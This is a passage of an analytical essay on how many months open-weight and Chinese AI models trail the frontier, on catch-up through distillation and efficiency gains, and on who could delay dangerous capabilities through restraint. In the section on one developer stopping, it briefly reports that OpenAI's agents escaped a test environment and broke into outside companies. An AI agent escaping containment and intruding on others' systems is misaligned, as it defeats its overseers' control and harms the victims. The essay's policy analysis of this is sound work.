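Small differences between scores may also be noise, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time on a random resample of the test results. If an open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the resamples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The resulting lag averaged four months, as mentioned earlier, or six months under a stricter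 rule that required the open-weight model's score to be higher than the leader's.

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were an average of three months behind from January 2023 to October 2025, a gap of about 7 index points. The gap since January 2026 has been 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, so the evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind is weak.

Both averages probably understate the lag. The index omits unreleased models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public tests.

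### Why a government test found eight months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own test results suggested about two months.

CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, where a student's score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

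*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI fitted *θ* and *δ* to the results and rescaled ability so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high, so DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. CAISI then drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models and measured how many months separated them.

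Much of the difference between CAISI's figures and DeepSeek's comes from CAISI's use of private tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79 percent. Some caution is warranted because CAISI is an American government body comparing Chinese and American products, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

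### The lag on cyberattacks

The lag on a particular capability can be shorter or longer than the lag on a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for breaking into computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them,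 and because a model might stall due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so followers seem to have gained ground on cyber tasks. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Its result therefore doesn't show how long followers will take to repeat those jumps. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using its own index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

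| Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, general index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight and closed models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
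| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A fair summary for late 2026 is four to eight months. Anyone using a figure from this range should say whether the tests were public and which capability they measured.

### How long a lead lasts

The leaders are much closer together. GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since, and the median leader has kept it for about seven weeks.

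The seven-week figure includes cases where a company beat its own score, so it does not measure the lag between companies. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and beat its score exactly seven weeks later with GPT-5.5 Pro. Measuring the lag between companies would require recording how long each company's best score lasted before another company beat it. That lag would usually be longer, and it would be more useful for judging what happens if one developer stops.

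### What shortens a lag

Followers catch up even though they have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Part of the explanation is that finding a method takes more resources than repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

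Hiring spreads methods too, but Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions. People have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, while leading companies can pay more and hire many of the best researchers from smaller ones.

A follower can also train its model on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation doesn't need much data either, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude.

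Distillation works less well as the follower's model shrinks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. The follower also needs access to the leader's model, which the leader can refuse. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by the full factor of ten.

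People who download released weights don't have to train a model, and they can sometimes run it on modest hardware. Models that run on consumer graphics cards have matched frontier performance within about a year. Using a released model can also be cheap. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

SemiAnalysis argues that the lag moves in cycles, growing when a frontier developer finds something new and shrinking as others work out how it did so. If so, any average would be misleading just after a major advance. Still, a new training run might take three months, so an average lag of four months leaves little time to study a rival's release and then copy it. Followers have probably started on many of the same ideas before the leader's model comes out.

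### How falling costs let outsiders catch up

A group that can't copy a capability cheaply can wait for it to become cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency improves every year, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less training compute. Suppose a training run costs *R* times as much as a group can afford, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the run costs *R*/*g*ᵗ times the group's budget. The group can afford it when this falls to 1, which happens when:

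*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

The answer depends heavily on *g*, and published estimates range from about 3 to 60. Ho and colleagues estimated 3 in 2024 and 6 in a 2025 paper with a different approach, according to Epoch AI's review. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. The table shows how long a group would wait for a run that costs 1,000 times its budget.

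| Yearly gain | Basis of the estimate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Models from 2012 to 2023, initial training only | 6.3 years |
| 6 | Statistical model, mostly initial training | 3.9 years |
| 16 | Models from 2023 to 2025, median across capability levels | 2.5 years |
| 60 | The same models, weighted average across levels | 1.7 years |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $41 million to train, or 1,000 times the budget of a group with $41,000. If the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the group could train one in mid-2029. At a factor of 16, it could have done so in September 2025.

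The formula covers only the computing cost of the final run. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, while the cost of staff, data and failed runs would lengthen it. The formula also assumes that the yearly gain stays the same and that the group can use every improvement, including those that companies keep secret.

### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 covers only initial training. The MIRI figures also include some of the progress in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they measure how quickly later models matched earlier ones. Catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use distillation.

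*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that agree much more closely: an 8-month halving time for the compute needed, which is a yearly gain of 2.8 times (2 to the power 12/8); a guess of about 4 times a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei; and a figure of about 3 from a study of prices for open-weight models. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle the rate for later developers using distillation.

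MIRI took one capability level at a time, found the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and drew a line through them. Each level's rate was based on only a few models, and one came out at about 30,000 a year. Such an outlier can pull a weighted average up to 60 while leaving the median at 16, so the median is the safer summary.

Choosing a poor starting model can produce absurd estimates of how fast compute efficiency improves. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the training compute, which implies a gain of about 3,000 times a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and clearly beat it with about a sixth of the compute, which implies a gain of only 2.8 times a year, or somewhat more given its higher score. The first rate is so high mostly because xAI used an unusually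 large amount of compute for the score Grok 4 got.

Training for the tests can inflate all of these estimates. Ho and colleagues' 2025 statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticised this assumption and argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Epoch AI's reviewer guesses a rate of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. On that guess, the 1,000-fold gap would close in 3 years, with a range of 1.8 to 10 years. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The evidence does not justify picking one rate, so a planner should use the whole range.

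### Why leaders gain from the same improvements

An improvement that reduces the compute needed for an old capability usually also helps the leaders train something better. In the 1,000-fold example, a 16-fold efficiency gain each year lets the small group reach the leader's original level after 2.5 years. If the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold a year over that period, in line with the growth in frontier training runs, the leader will have the same improved software and about 43 times its original compute. The compute gap will then have grown from 1,000-fold to 43,000-fold.

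Open-weight developers have kept their lag to months because their budgets have also grown. Epoch AI tentatively believes that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, though American data centres now under construction could widen it.

A frontier developer may also gain much more than a university from the same idea, because some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

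### Where important methods came from

The frontier's dependence on the wider field is harder to measure than a lag. One approach is to trace the methods in current models to the organisations that first described them. The table lists eight well-known examples.

| Method | What it does | First described by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | Lets a model look back at the most relevant words | University of Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen | 2014 |
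| Transformer | Builds the whole model around attention | Google | 2017 |
| Scaling laws for language models | Predict how performance improves with size, data and compute | OpenAI | 2020 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Tell the model where each token is | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | 2021 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | 2022 |
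| Chinchilla scaling | Balances model size against training data | DeepMind | 2022 |
| Group relative policy optimisation | Makes reinforcement learning cheaper | DeepSeek | 2024 |
| Large-scale reasoning training | Teaches a model to work through a problem before answering | OpenAI | 2024 |

Four of the eight came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, but that share means little because it depends on how the list was chosen. Someone who preferred engineering tricks could fill the list with university papers.

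The Transformer shows how hard it is to assign credit. Its eight authors developed it at Google, but its central idea, attention, came from academic research on translation three years earlier. It also uses residual connections, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015 to make deep networks easier to train, and layer normalisation, which came from Toronto in 2016. Google's contribution was to remove the older parts of the network that read text one word at a time, which let many chips work on a sentence at once. Crediting Google with the whole improvement would overlook this earlier research, though the earlier ideas would have been much less useful without Google's change.

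### The case that frontier developers need few outside ideas

Weighting methods by how much they improved efficiency gives large companies more credit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

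If the gain keeps growing at that rate, it is proportional to training compute raised to the power *a*:

*a* = ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

The gain would be about 290-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 14,000-fold at 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 10²³ gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The other improvements they studied added little, and their benefits did not grow with scale. On this account, most of the measured progress came from using ever more compute with these two ideas, both of which came from companies now owned by Google's parent.

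Testing ideas also takes compute. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. For Chinchilla, DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the right balance of model size and data. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones. When a university publishes several promising methods, a frontier developer may still have to do most of the work of finding which ones work in large models.

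Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that if efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, though their designs are not very different. He thinks carefully selected and AI-generated training data explain much of the improvement. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars on data and publish little about it, so the rest of the field probably contributes less to data than to model design.

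### The case that outside ideas still matter

Gundlach and colleagues' results also contain evidence for the opposite answer. The Transformer was already ahead at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a run that takes about two and a half seconds on one H100 at the speed used earlier for large runs. Its advantage became much larger at scale, but it could be noticed without a frontier budget. The bigger model in Google's 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which a well-equipped university group could have managed.

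The result for 10²³ FLOP also depends on the trend continuing for at least five powers of ten beyond their experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. They did not measure the gains from further training, and they did not measure the gains from better data by experiment. Their total implies an average gain of 2.23× a year, well below most other estimates. If those estimates are right, some of the progress must have come from elsewhere.

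Small efficiency gains can also save large sums. If FlashAttention makes a training run 20 percent cheaper, a developer that would otherwise have spent $800 million saves $160 million. DeepSeek developed methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning with far less compute than the leading organisations had. As Epoch AI points out, large companies can also copy smaller ones, and they still follow the academic literature.

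A frontier developer could probably keep improving its models for a year or two without any new outside papers, using more compute, better data and its own unpublished methods, but over a decade it seems to depend on outside research much more. Attention took three years to lead to the Transformer, and it took another three for GPT-3 to show what a very large Transformer could do. With delays this long, a paper that few people have read may already contain the idea that matters most in 2032.

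A better measurement would start with a model whose developer has described its methods in detail, such as DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could find the first paper on each method, then retrain small versions of the model at several sizes, leaving out one method at a time. This would show how much each method saves and whether the saving grows with scale. It would not show how soon someone else would have had the same idea, and it couldn't cover the closed models at the frontier.

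### When two students replicated GPT-2

OpenAI's early attempt to hold back a language model, GPT-2, shows how both links can work together. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it studied the risks.

On 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, from Brown University's master's programme in computer science, published the weights of their own replication. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the full GPT-2, and performed similarly on standard tests. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it.

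The replication was much easier because OpenAI had described the design in a paper and released code and smaller versions, although it withheld the largest model. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted another research group's program and rebuilt the training data by following OpenAI's method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Transformer design they copied had come from a paper published by Google.

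In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported reproducing GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100 chips for $672. The cost had fallen 74-fold in less than five years, or about 2.4-fold a year, because of both cheaper computing and better software. A developer who used the best current methods instead of reproducing GPT-2's old design could reach the same performance for less.

Matching a frontier model that a company withholds today would be much harder. Renting the chips for a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $816 million, some 16,000 times what Gokaslan and Cohen used. If training efficiency improved 16-fold each year, two students with their budget would have to wait about three and a half years. If it improved threefold, they would wait almost nine. They would probably have no detailed paper to follow, and they could not train on the model's outputs if the company kept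 it entirely to itself. Only an organisation with thousands of chips and experienced staff, such as another frontier developer or one of the Chinese companies a few months behind, could match the model within six months.

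## Deciding whose restraint would matter

If a group holds back, it gains time only if nobody outside can quickly do the same work and its own members keep to the agreement. Four questions therefore make a test for any layer:

- Could anyone outside it do the work instead?
- How long would they take?
- How many parties inside it would have to agree?
- Could the others see if one of them broke the agreement?

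Few groups do well on all four. The people one company could not replace are easy to bring together, but a rival could carry on without them. Machine learning authors as a whole have few substitutes, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, and a single author could break the agreement using only a laptop.

### How much delay a pause can gain

If some developers agree to stop working towards a capability, they delay it by roughly the length of the pause or the lag of the best team outside the agreement, whichever is shorter. If that team is four months behind, a two-year pause delays the capability by about four months, ending when the outside team reaches it.

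The relevant measure for a pause is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which the pseudonymous writer scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Published lags are backward-looking, so they don't quite measure this gap, which nobody can observe in advance.

A simple formula turns the measured lag into an estimate of the delay. Let *g* be the measured lag in months, *h* the number of months the leader would still have needed to reach the dangerous capability, and *r* the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's old speed. The follower has *g* + *h* months of the leader's progress to make, so the delay is:

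*D* = (*g* + *h*)/*r* − *h*

Suppose the follower is 6 months behind the leader, and the leader is 12 months away from a capability. If the follower moves at the leader's old speed, the delay is 6 months. If it slows to 0.8 times that speed because it has no new models to copy, the delay is 10.5 months. If it speeds up to 1.2 times that speed, perhaps because its own AI agents are improving, the delay is 3 months.

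The main dispute is how far followers would slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American part, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. Much of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens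 that lead by 6.5 months, based on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's distillation of R1.

The 13-month estimate looks reasonable but is sensitive to assumptions. It implies that effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency) grows about 13-fold a year. Hardware growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improving threefold would give almost exactly that rate. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead, a 16-fold advantage would be equal to only about nine months of growth.

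Other estimates are broadly similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the lag at three to six months and cites Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks it could almost double without distillation.

During a pause, followers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released, so the extra delay would apply mainly to capabilities beyond those models. They may already be losing that access. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. If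 it does, followers would be further behind when a pause began, but the pause would slow them less because they would already be copying less.

### One developer, the closed developers, or everyone near the frontier

If a single developer stops, it delays frontier progress by the length of its lead over the next developer, or not at all if it isn't in the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

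OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a partial test. In July its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

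OpenAI's pauses did not stop other companies from advancing the frontier. On 9 November Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Tom's Hardware found Fable 5.2 at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. The pauses may still have delayed something, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have released otherwise.

If every closed developer stopped, the developers of open-weight models would eventually take the lead. Based on the measured lags, this would take four to eight months, or perhaps 13 to 14 if they lost the benefit of following American work. New capabilities would then first appear in models whose weights are available to anyone. For a hazard such as cyberattacks by ordinary criminals, that could be worse than a closed company developing the capability first and restricting access to it.

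Under the strict count of five frontier developers, stopping all of them gains about the same delay, because they keep most of their best models closed and the agreement doesn't cover the followers a few months behind. To gain much more, the agreement must also cover the ten organisations that might reach the frontier next, for a total of 15 parties.

If all 15 stopped, the length of the delay would depend on newcomers. Suppose the capability needs a training run like Grok 4's, at $816 million in rent, and a newcomer can spend $50 million. The price would have to fall about 16-fold, which would take one year if efficiency improves 16-fold a year and two and a half years if it improves threefold a year. The slower rate is more plausible in a pause, since many of the organisations finding the improvements would have stopped too. The newcomer could shorten the wait by raising more money.

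### The cost of each extra party

Suppose each party to a one-year deal has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* keep it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 74 percent for six parties and 21 percent for thirty. Thirty parties would do as well as six only if each were about 99 percent reliable. Over three consecutive one-year deals on the same terms, the six would have a 40 percent chance of no breach.

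| Who stops | Parties | Chance that all comply | Likely delay if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | 1 | 0.95 | zero to a few months |
| The five frontier developers | 5 | 0.77 | 4 to 8 months, perhaps up to 14 |
| All 15 organisations at or near the frontier | 15 | 0.46 | a year or more, very uncertain |

Independence is unrealistic because the same events affect everybody. A rumour that China had made a breakthrough would reach all American companies in the same week, and a new law would bind them all at once.

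The effect can be large. Suppose four years in five are calm, with each party 99 percent reliable, and one in five is tense, with each party only 79 percent reliable. The average is still 95 percent, but the probability that all thirty parties comply is now 0.59 instead of 0.21, and the probability that all six comply is 0.80. However, failures are concentrated in the tense years, when about six of the thirty would break the deal, which would be much harder to contain than a single breach.

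How soon others would notice a breach matters as much as how many parties there are. If inspectors would notice a secret training run within a month, a company that cheats gains roughly a month's lead before its rivals resume work. If nobody would notice for a year, even a company that wants everyone to slow down has a strong reason to cheat, or to assume that others are cheating.

Small groups reached agreements quickly in 2026, though not agreements to stop. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal that covers internal controls,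 an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord has six signatories, the same number as in the calculation, but they include a chip supplier and no Chinese developer. The accord would help outsiders check a later agreement on pace. It does not limit anyone's training, so full compliance would not by itself delay a capability.

A deal to slow down might also be illegal, because regulators may treat competitors that agree to produce less as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that bound each company separately would avoid this problem, and companies would then need to obey the law rather than trust each other.

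### The case for restraint by frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for concentrating on the frontier. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that it is hard to stop people from misusing a deployed model, and that capabilities then spread widely. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator with enforcement powers. This approach suits a small group that reaches new capabilities before anyone else.

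Three years later the head of a frontier developer called for the group to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could become catastrophic with stronger models. It proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. It did not ask anyone to halt training, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

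Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the rules Anthropic's CEO wants in law. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. It has postponed the pretraining (the initial training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller internal research continues.

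The November delay seems at odds with Anthropic's own policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This condition makes some sense under the delay calculation, because a developer that stops without a lead gains the world no time. But stopping can still keep the developer from causing an accident itself, which is a reason to stop regardless of what rivals do.

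The usual objection is that if American companies slowed and Chinese ones did not, an authoritarian government might control the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than people assume. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a company that gives up half its computing power does not lose half its lead. IFP's 16-fold advantage is four doublings, which correspond to 13 months, so giving up half would reduce the lead by about 3.25 months. Giving up three-quarters would reduce it by 6.5 months, roughly the whole lead as people measure it now, unless Chinese developers slowed as well.

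This reply supports a moderate slowdown much better than an indefinite one. If the frontier stopped moving, followers would eventually pass it even without copying. The evidence on how much they copy is also limited, and Hindustan Times reports that some Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise. Cutting off distillation could push their companies to develop their own methods.

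Amodei gives other reasons against a pause, including the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The question is useful for anyone who objects by pointing to China, because it separates people who would accept a universal pause, and so need better verification and diplomacy, from people who would still refuse because they disagree about the size of the danger.

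Verification is the weakest part of the developers' case so far. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing makes it likely that the schedule changed, but not that the delay slowed progress much. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway.

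Embedded evaluators could settle this if they saw the training schedule and the computing cluster's records. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators not quite as much access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has offered to publish perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity could reveal a sudden jump at one company but would be a poor basis for comparing several.

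Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. Both could be partly right. A law's threshold matters more than its supporters' motives, because a low threshold would burden small developers that could not delay or advance the frontier.

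### The case for acting through chip and cloud suppliers

A government that can't trust developers could instead limit their access to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable, suppliers can exclude a buyer, people can count chips, and a few companies control most of the supply chain. A government could use computing power to see who is training large models, direct resources to particular projects, or enforce a rule by cutting off those who break it.

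Only a few suppliers would therefore need to agree, and their restraint could also affect developers who would never sign an agreement. But restraint by suppliers works slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls are less effective at stopping an individual training run than at holding back a whole ecosystem. A company short of chips can put most of them into one important run and leave fewer for experiments and customers.

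Events in late 2026 fit that view. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases as a result, and that the region was left with spare computing capacity. Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" in its essay on AI leadership in 2028, but Anthropic competes with the companies they restrict, so its judgement needs independent support. The reported Z.ai delay provides some, but it is still only an allegation.

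The main weakness is that customers can switch suppliers. Chinese companies can use Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to them. A supplier also loses money when it refuses a customer. UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the calls to slow down. Suppliers are therefore unlikely to show restraint voluntarily, and in most of the cases that supporters cite, a government forced them to.

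Controls that slow Chinese developers could still lengthen the delay from an American pause by lowering *r* in the formula. If the capability is 12 months away and followers are 6 months behind, cutting their speed from 0.8 to 0.7 of the leader's would raise the delay from 10.5 months to nearly 14.

### The case for acting through staff

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. All 1,134 signatories at launch worked for companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

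Frontier companies compete hard for staff, who have knowledge that outsiders lack. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, rivals become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees can influence several companies without stopping work at any of them.

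The letter is weak evidence that they would stop. Signers asked for tools to slow development if it became necessary, but did not promise to stop working. Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed it in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Signing a statement that one's employer supports takes much less courage than refusing an assignment.

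Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up only about 14 percent of the two companies' roughly 9,800 employees, using the latest totals for each. But a strike wouldn't need many people if it included those who knew how to keep a large training run going, and outsiders can't tell how many of those people signed.

When one researcher leaves, a company can usually hire a replacement or redistribute the work, and AI agents make both easier. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September in protest at the race towards self-improving AI, but Anthropic still released a model that month and two more in November. When researchers leave one at a time, the company may also lose the people most likely to object from inside.

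Management can move staff on a larger scale. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. That would be around 5 percent of its roughly 3,000 technical staff. Most came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, so the effect on capability research could be larger than the share suggests.

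### The case for restraint across the wider field

If efficiency keeps improving, a limit on training compute becomes weaker every year. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a way to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, tracks AI chips, and prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Some research on algorithms would therefore be illegal even for people with few chips.

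The team did not stop at a compute limit because efficiency gains would weaken it. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would achieve after five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. At 16-fold a year, reaching that level would take only two years. Slowing algorithmic research would keep the limit useful for longer and slow the newcomers who might replace frontier developers during a pause.

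Agreement is hardest at this layer. Hundreds of thousands of people publish, and most of the authors active in one year no longer appear in the publication record four years later. Inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply, but they can't find an idea that way because it needs no building. A ban broad enough to cover every useful method would also cover much harmless research, including work on making models safer or cheaper to run.

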